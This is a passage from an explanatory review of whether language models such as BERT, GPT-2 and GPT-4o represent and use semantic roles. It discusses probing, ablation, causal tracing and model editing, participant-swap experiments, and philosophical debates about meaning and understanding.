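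They also report that Pythia and Llama share 51% of their most important components. This figure is hard to interpret for attention heads, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and Llama has four times as many per layer. An overlap of 51% between two lists of 30 means about 20 shared items. Both models have 16 feed-forward blocks, and the lists can also include the input and the output. If the researchers matched components by layer and number, these 18 items could account for most of the overlap even if no heads were similar.

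The study does not show whether BERT and GPT-2 use the role information found in them, because it tests neither model and does not include agents or patients. Other interventions come closer but don't settle the question either. Switching off agent-selective neurons in GPT-2 Small harmed a probe's performance, but nobody measured the effect on the model's own predictions. The edits that moved words between positions in GPT-OSS-20b did not separate semantic roles from grammar.

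### What happens when participants swap places

A model's predictions can show whether it uses roles even if the responsible components are unknown. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used 88 sentences from a psycholinguistic experiment. For instance, "served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but not for "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had". The two sentences contain the same words, and the customer and the waitress are both people.

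| Result | BERT, 110 million parameters | BERT, 340 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verb more probable in the right context | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| More probable by over 0.01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| Top prediction is people's most common answer | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Top five predictions include it | 27.3% | 37.5% |

A model that ignored the order of the participants would score 50% in the first row, so BERT does respond to the swap. But the difference in probability is often tiny. By comparison, when people filled in the last word, the share who chose a given verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two contexts. In the waitress example, both versions of BERT gave "served" a much higher probability in the right context, but it was their top prediction in both.

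Ettinger also replaced one of the two nouns with a vague word such as "one" or "other". The larger BERT lost about half of its top-five accuracy, while the smaller one lost little. The smaller model, which has the agent head, seems to choose a verb mainly from one noun or the other. Using roles would require combining both nouns with the structure of the sentence.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on sentences from the same experiment, cut off at the verb. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives a word. If a swap lowers the probability of "served" from 1/4 to 1/16, the word's surprisal rises from 2 to 4. A larger rise means that the swap affects the prediction more strongly.

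In GPT-2 Small, swapping the participants had no clear effect, but replacing one with someone less suitable did, as when an author hires "readers" instead of an "illustrator". The model therefore responded to which people were involved, but not to who did what. The larger models did better, and all seven responded most strongly when the verb changed form, as in "the hearty meal was devoured" and "the hearty meal was devouring". The researchers suspect that the models relied on word forms in these verb changes instead of working out the roles.

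One of GPT-2's attention heads attended mainly to the waitress when she was the subject and to the customer when the two swapped, but the model's prediction of "served" did not adjust. Lee and colleagues picked the head that attends most from the verb to its subject, one of the four subject heads that Ryu and Lewis had identified in 2021. It gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 and the object 0.18, and these figures hardly changed after the swap.

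This is the clearest case in GPT-2 of a sensible attention pattern without the matching behaviour, but the evidence has limits. The researchers chose the head because it attends to subjects in these same sentences, so some success was guaranteed. All the sentences with swapped participants are active, so the head may respond only to grammar. The matching behaviour also requires GPT-2 to know that waitresses usually serve customers. GPT-2 might identify the participants correctly but lack that knowledge, or it might have trouble combining the two.

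A linear probe gave some support to this last explanation. It classified whether a verb suited its participants, using the verb's hidden state. The probe did little better than chance in GPT-2 Small, but its accuracy reached about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and the larger BERT, and 80–90% in the larger RoBERTa. For swapped participants, its accuracy in the larger RoBERTa fell from 90% to 70% in the final layers, so a model may compute whether a verb fits and partly lose that information before it makes a prediction.

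People are not immediately sensitive to such swaps either. The N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, is larger for unexpected words, but it is similar for "served" in both contexts. People do take the roles into account when they have time to complete the sentence. This delay makes GPT-2 Small's result seem less strange, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses roles later on.

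Combining these sentences with ablation would test the agent head more directly. Researchers could switch off head 5 in layer 11 and check whether BERT becomes less sensitive to swapped participants while its other predictions stay the same. They would have to include passive sentences and look for backup heads. Denning and colleagues measured the head's attention but did not switch it off.

### Does a location show where to intervene?

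The place where a model holds role information may not be the easiest place to change its behaviour. Research on facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, shows that the two places do not always match. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. They added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Then they restored the original activity a few layers at a time and scored those layers by the fraction of the lost probability that returned. Layers that raised the probability to 0.462, for example, would score 0.5.

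They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model would give a different, false answer. The edits did not work better at layers with high tracing scores, although they should have if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers.

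The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing score raised this to only 94.8%. This may be partly because edits succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues report similar results with other models, editing methods and measures of success. When they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, the scores were related to success, but the choice of layer still explained far more of the variation.

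A likely explanation is that each layer adds its output to the same hidden state. An edit at layer 6 can add enough evidence for the new answer to outweigh the old one, even if the old answer comes from layer 18. Such an edit shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally gets the answer from there.

Results from 2026 suggest that whether a location is a good guide to editing depends on the model and the method. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing scores and editing success were strongly correlated across the layers of one model, LLaDA (0.98), but much less so in another, Dream (0.33). In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language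 Models* (2026), stronger tracing effects went with better edits. Some researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026).

A model can store in its weights the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but it has to work out in each sentence whether the lawyer is the agent. The results for facts may therefore not carry over directly to roles, but the same caution applies. If rewriting the weights of a head changed BERT's predictions about who saved whom, that would show that the head can influence those predictions, but not that BERT normally works out the roles there.

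## Does finding role information show that a model understands?

Finding role information inside BERT or GPT-2 does not show that either model understands sentences. The model would also have to represent the roles and use them, and using them would have to amount to understanding. Whether it does depends on what "understanding" means, which researchers dispute. Failing to find role information does not prove that it is absent either, because it may be there in a form that the probe could not read.

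### Understanding as assigning roles

Denning and colleagues ask whether models understand sentences "in the minimal sense" of representing who did what to whom. They chose this sense because they think many critics demand too much of language models by expecting common sense, good reasoning or experience of the things described. Denning and colleagues argue that in people these belong to thinking, not to language. A model that fails a logic puzzle may still have understood the sentences in it, just as someone who fails to paint a copy of a picture may still have seen it clearly.

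This argument draws on *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), in which Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to achieve things in the world. A network of areas in the human brain supports formal competence but not, for example, logical or social reasoning. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, locate these areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Denning and colleagues add that working out semantic roles engages this network, so they consider this task a fair test of language itself.

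Whether roles count as formal competence is less clear. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts sounds, word forms, syntax and word meanings as formal competence, and roles depend on combining several of these. But in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) treat tracking who takes part in which events as functional competence. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises the more basic objection that language and thought need not develop separately in a person, even if they use different brain mechanisms.

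The minimal sense is also easy to satisfy. A short program could label the noun before an active verb, or the noun after "by" in a passive, as the agent. It would get every sentence in Denning and colleagues' first experiment right, but few people would say that it understood what saving someone involves. Assigning roles is therefore more convincing as a requirement for understanding than as a definition of it, since a system that can tell who saved whom may still understand very little else.

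### Does meaning need a link to the world?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains.

Bender and Koller compare a language model trained only on text to an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land. The octopus learns to use their words correctly but never sees what the words refer to. Knowing which words tend to occur near "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut. On Bender and Koller's view, BERT could assign the roles in every sentence correctly and still not know what any sentence means.

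Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this assumes what it needs to prove, namely that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to it, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on particular objects. A country could make its stamps out of glass or track them entirely online, and people would still call them stamps because people buy them to have letters delivered.

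Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from how a concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Text contains a lot of evidence about these relations, so a model could learn part of what words mean from text alone.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's design, training data and training task cannot settle what meanings it has, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. If they are right, studies of hidden states matter a great deal. They cite studies in which the relations between a model's word representations resemble those in people. Denning and colleagues examined these relations for whole sentences, and their results are awkward for Piantadosi and Hill because the relations between hidden states did not match human ratings when two participants swapped places.

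But similarity is only one kind of relation. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way. By the same reasoning, a model has the concept of an agent if it draws the right conclusions about agents, which cosine similarity does not test. After "the author was saved by the lawyer", for example, the model should rate "the author thanked the lawyer" as more likely than "the lawyer thanked the author".

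The coconut remains the hardest case for Piantadosi and Hill, because the octopus knows many relations between words and still cannot find a coconut. Some philosophers doubt that a word can have a sense without referring to anything. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Evans thought this impossible, and that Dummett described a word's sense as a way to determine what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but they cite evidence that models need only a few examples to match the colour relations they learned from text to real colours, so the missing link between words and things may be small.

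Other philosophers still tie meaning to reference but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with the thing referred to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used his name. A model that learns from the community's writing may inherit this ability. In a 2022 survey of researchers working on language technology, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

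This dispute matters less for semantic roles than for the meanings of words such as "coconut". In a reversible sentence, word order and grammar determine the roles, and both are in the text. A model could therefore identify who saved whom even if Bender and Koller are right that it has not learned what "save" means. Their argument concerns models trained only on text, so it applies to BERT and GPT-2 but less clearly to newer models that also learn from images.

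### From decodable to represented

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the "decoder's dictum", the idea that a classifier's ability to read information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They count a state as a representation only if it carries information and the system uses the state because of that information, and a classifier tests only the first condition.

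Information can be present before anything has been understood. One neuroscientist points out that the cells carrying signals out of the eye already contain all the visual information that the brain can act on, and the rest of the visual system puts it into a more usable form. Similarly, the words of "the author was saved by the lawyer" and their order already determine the roles. Nobody would say that a printed page represents agents, even though a powerful enough classifier could work out the agent from the sentence on it.

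Neuroscientists mostly use linear classifiers to avoid this problem, since a single neuron could in principle combine its inputs in the same way. Ritchie and colleagues argue that even linear classifiers find patterns that the brain does not use. In one study, a linear classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from V5/MT+, which other evidence shows is the area specialised for motion. Similarly, the layer or head with the highest role score in BERT may not be the one that most affects BERT's output.

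Linear probes are easier to justify in language models than in the brain. A brain scan measures blood flow, which only indirectly reflects what neurons pass to each other. A probe on BERT can read the same numbers as the next layer, which also starts by computing weighted sums of them. If a linear probe can identify the agent from those numbers, the next layer could too, but the probe's success doesn't show that it does.

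Researchers can also decode roles from human brains. Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, found an area whose activity distinguishes "the dog chased the man" from "the man chased the dog". According to Yale Scientific, a student magazine, they varied the sentences' meaning separately from their wording, and each small region they measured contained roughly a million neurons.

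This parallel is useful, but it does not show that BERT understands. We already knew that people can tell who chased whom, because they can answer the question. Frankland and Greene started from that ability and looked for where the brain supports it. Someone who infers understanding from a probe's score reasons in the opposite direction, from the location to the ability.

### From represented to used

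Under Ritchie and colleagues' definition, a model that never uses its role information does not represent roles. Some researchers use "represent" more loosely, for information in a format that the system could use. Showing that a model represents roles in this looser sense does not show that it uses the information, and there is little evidence so far that BERT and GPT-2 do.

One source of evidence is whether the information is easier to detect when behaviour is correct. In a study that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people in a brain scanner had to tell shapes apart. A classifier could read the shape category from two brain areas, but in just one of them its success depended on whether the person answered correctly. That area is more likely to have guided the answers. A similar test for BERT could check whether a role probe does better on sentences where BERT favours the right verb.

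Ritchie and colleagues do not think this would be enough, because the information in one area may only accompany the information that another area uses. They want the detailed pattern of activity to predict detailed behaviour. For example, people respond faster to pictures whose brain activity is further from a classifier's dividing line, as expected if clearer signals are easier to act on. The equivalent in a language model would be more confident predictions for sentences with a clearer agent signal.

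Researchers can go further with models because they can change the internal states directly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and most strongly when the bridge itself is present. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

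The philosophical accounts that Beckmann and Queloz draw on require a feature to play a causal role in behaviour and to help explain why the model succeeds. The bridge experiment clearly shows that the feature meets the first condition. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the feature was raised to ten times its normal maximum, far outside ordinary operation.

BERT's layer 11 head has passed only the first part of such a test, because it responds to agents in different constructions. The next step would be to make a small change to BERT's internal activations so that they represent the author as the agent, and see whether BERT's predictions change as they would if it were given the reversed sentence.

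### From used to understood

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding and propose a kind of internal evidence for each. The last column applies their scheme to semantic roles.

| Level | What the model has | For semantic roles |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites many appearances of one thing | A signal for agents, whatever the wording |
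| State of the world | Facts that link such features, updated as things change | A record that this lawyer saved this author |
| Principled | A compact procedure that covers many cases | One way of finding the agent in every construction |

Their clearest example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, but with 113 positions instead of 12. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had begun to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, which gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.

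Nobody has found a procedure as general as this for roles in BERT or GPT-2. Researchers have tested the layer 11 head only on sentences about a transfer. Invented verbs would be a good test of generality, because someone who doesn't know what "blick" means can still tell from "the author was blicked by the lawyer" that the lawyer did the blicking.

Even a model with such a procedure may not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised phrases to general procedures, that run in parallel and sometimes compete. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handles the form of a logical argument correctly, but other parts of the model that respond to plausible content often outweighed it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits.

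The same could easily happen with roles, since plausibility usually gives the right answer in ordinary text. Given "the dog was chewed by the bone", a model might compute from the grammar that the bone did the chewing, but still answer "the dog" when asked, because dogs chew bones. It would then get the sentence wrong despite having the mechanism for understanding it.

People use such shortcuts too. Denning and colleagues note that it is unclear how automatically people work out roles from grammar alone when they haven't been told to pay attention to it. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from language models in being able to notice a shortcut and override it. They conclude that language models have some forms of understanding, but that success on a task is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

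Bender and Koller could accept all these findings and still deny that the models understand, because none of the findings shows that the models connect words to the world. Beckmann and Queloz's argument persuades only people who already agree that understanding consists in grasping connections.

### From "not found" to "absent"

A failed probe does not show that information is missing. In an example from Ritchie and colleagues, recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that certain brain areas strongly distinguish one face from another, but classifiers could not identify the faces from scans of the same areas.

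Othello-GPT, a model with GPT-2's design, is an even closer parallel. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers first trained linear probes to read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes made many errors. More powerful probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, but a powerful probe might be computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the model.

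Other researchers then trained linear probes to read "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". These probes were almost perfect. The information had been in a simple form, but the earlier probes had used the wrong categories.

The reason is the same as in the earlier example of voice and word order. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can read *m* directly, but it cannot multiply *m* by *t*, so it fails to find black discs even though the model represents the board clearly.

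When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model was using a representation that the first linear probes had missed.

Denning and colleagues' classifier may have missed roles for a similar reason. It tested for information about whether two sentences have the same roles. BERT and GPT-2 never need that information to predict a word, although they may need information about who the giver is.

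If researchers try several sensible categories and tokens without finding roles, and the same kind of probe finds other information in the same tokens, the failure suggests that roles are at least hard for later layers to read. Denning and colleagues point out that linear methods have found sentiment, truthfulness and plausibility in hidden states. Their negative result is therefore some evidence that roles are less accessible in summary tokens, but not that the models lack them.

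### Why not ask the model?

Instead of probing a model, researchers could ask it who gave the milk. Denning and colleagues decided against this for several reasons. To answer a question about agents, a model has to understand the question and the word "agent" as well as the sentence. It might also answer correctly by using a shortcut or a memorised pattern. If its answers change with the wording of the question, it is hard to know whether the problem lies in the model or the question. Denning and colleagues also cite Hu and Levy (2023), among others, for evidence that prompting a model and examining it directly can give different results.

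A strong opposing argument is that understanding matters because it lets someone do things such as answer questions and cope with new situations. If a model held perfect role information but never used it to answer correctly, there would be little point in saying that it understood. We also judge people by their answers, as Denning and colleagues did when they asked participants to rate sentences.

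Better questions can address some of their objections. "Who gave the milk?" does not require a model to know the word "agent", and reversible sentences rule out guesses based on plausibility. Probes can also pick up shortcuts, as happened with the classifiers that learned details of particular sentence structures. Measuring the probability a model assigns to each possible next word is a useful compromise, because it tests behaviour without requiring the model to follow instructions.

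The two methods also suit different models. Prompts work best on models further trained to follow instructions. Denning and colleagues left out models trained on human feedback, which they count as non-linguistic information. Their results therefore provide little evidence about chatbots, and a chatbot's correct answers do not show what BERT learned.

### What models say about agents

Spaulding and colleagues tested how well models label semantic roles when prompted. Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. They gave it verbs and participants from OntoNotes, a large collection of labelled text, and asked for the PropBank labels. The table shows its accuracy on 44,609 verb–participant pairs when the researchers had already marked the verb, its sense and the participants.

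| Prompt | Arg0 | Arg1 | All numbered roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One participant at a time | 78.9% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| All participants of a verb together | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Step by step, with earlier steps correct | 94.4% | 96.0% | 94.2% |

Changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's score for Arg0, the most agent-like participant, by 16 points. The model cannot have learned more about agents between the two prompts, so the lower score must partly reflect how the researchers asked. They suggest that presenting all the participants together may stop the model from giving two of them the same role.

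When GPT-4o had to do every step itself, its accuracy was below 25%. An answer counted only if the model found exactly the right verb, sense, participant and role. If each of these four steps succeeded 70% of the time independently, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. Spaulding and colleagues take the low score as evidence that language models struggle with complex analysis of meaning, but they trace it to errors in the earlier steps, so it is not evidence that GPT-4o is bad at roles.

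On a separate set of 1,054 pairs, where models labelled one participant at a time, GPT-4o scored 87.0% and the best of the smaller models, a version of Qwen2.5, scored 61.0%. Llama 2, one of the models that Denning and colleagues probed, scored 25.3%, below the 36.9% expected from random guessing. A model that had no information about roles should still have matched the random score if it always gave a valid label. Llama 2 therefore probably often failed to answer in the required form, which is the problem that Denning and colleagues wanted to avoid.

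Spaulding and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about proto-role properties, such as whether a participant caused the event or acted on purpose. GPT-4o gave the label Arg0 to 90.5% of the participants that it classified as causing the event, although only 31% of all participants in the data are Arg0. It gave the label Arg1 to 70.8% of those that it classified as changing state, compared with 43.8% of those that it classified as not changing state. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has something like the structure that Dowty proposed.

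The answers fit together, but GPT-4o gave the properties and the roles in the same response, so it may have made one match the other. Having to consider the properties also did not help much. In the prompts that covered all participants together, accuracy fell from 93.6% to between 89.0% and 91.5%.

GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that grammatical position still influenced it. Half of the patients it mislabelled were subjects, where an agent would normally be. One example is "they", which refers to old wineskins, in "They would break, the wine would spill out". GPT-4o called the wineskins the agent of the breaking when it wasn't asked about properties, but correctly labelled them as the patient when it was.

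These scores come from ordinary text, where plausibility often reveals the roles, and the researchers cannot rule out that GPT-4o saw the test data in training. They warn against reading the results as proof that models "truly 'understand'" agency. The scores do show that weak results for BERT and GPT-2 do not generalize to all language models. GPT-4o is two years old, and current models are far more capable, so its errors should not be taken as their limits. A better test of a current model would use the sentences about giving, with invented verbs and plain questions such as "Who blicked the milk to whom?"
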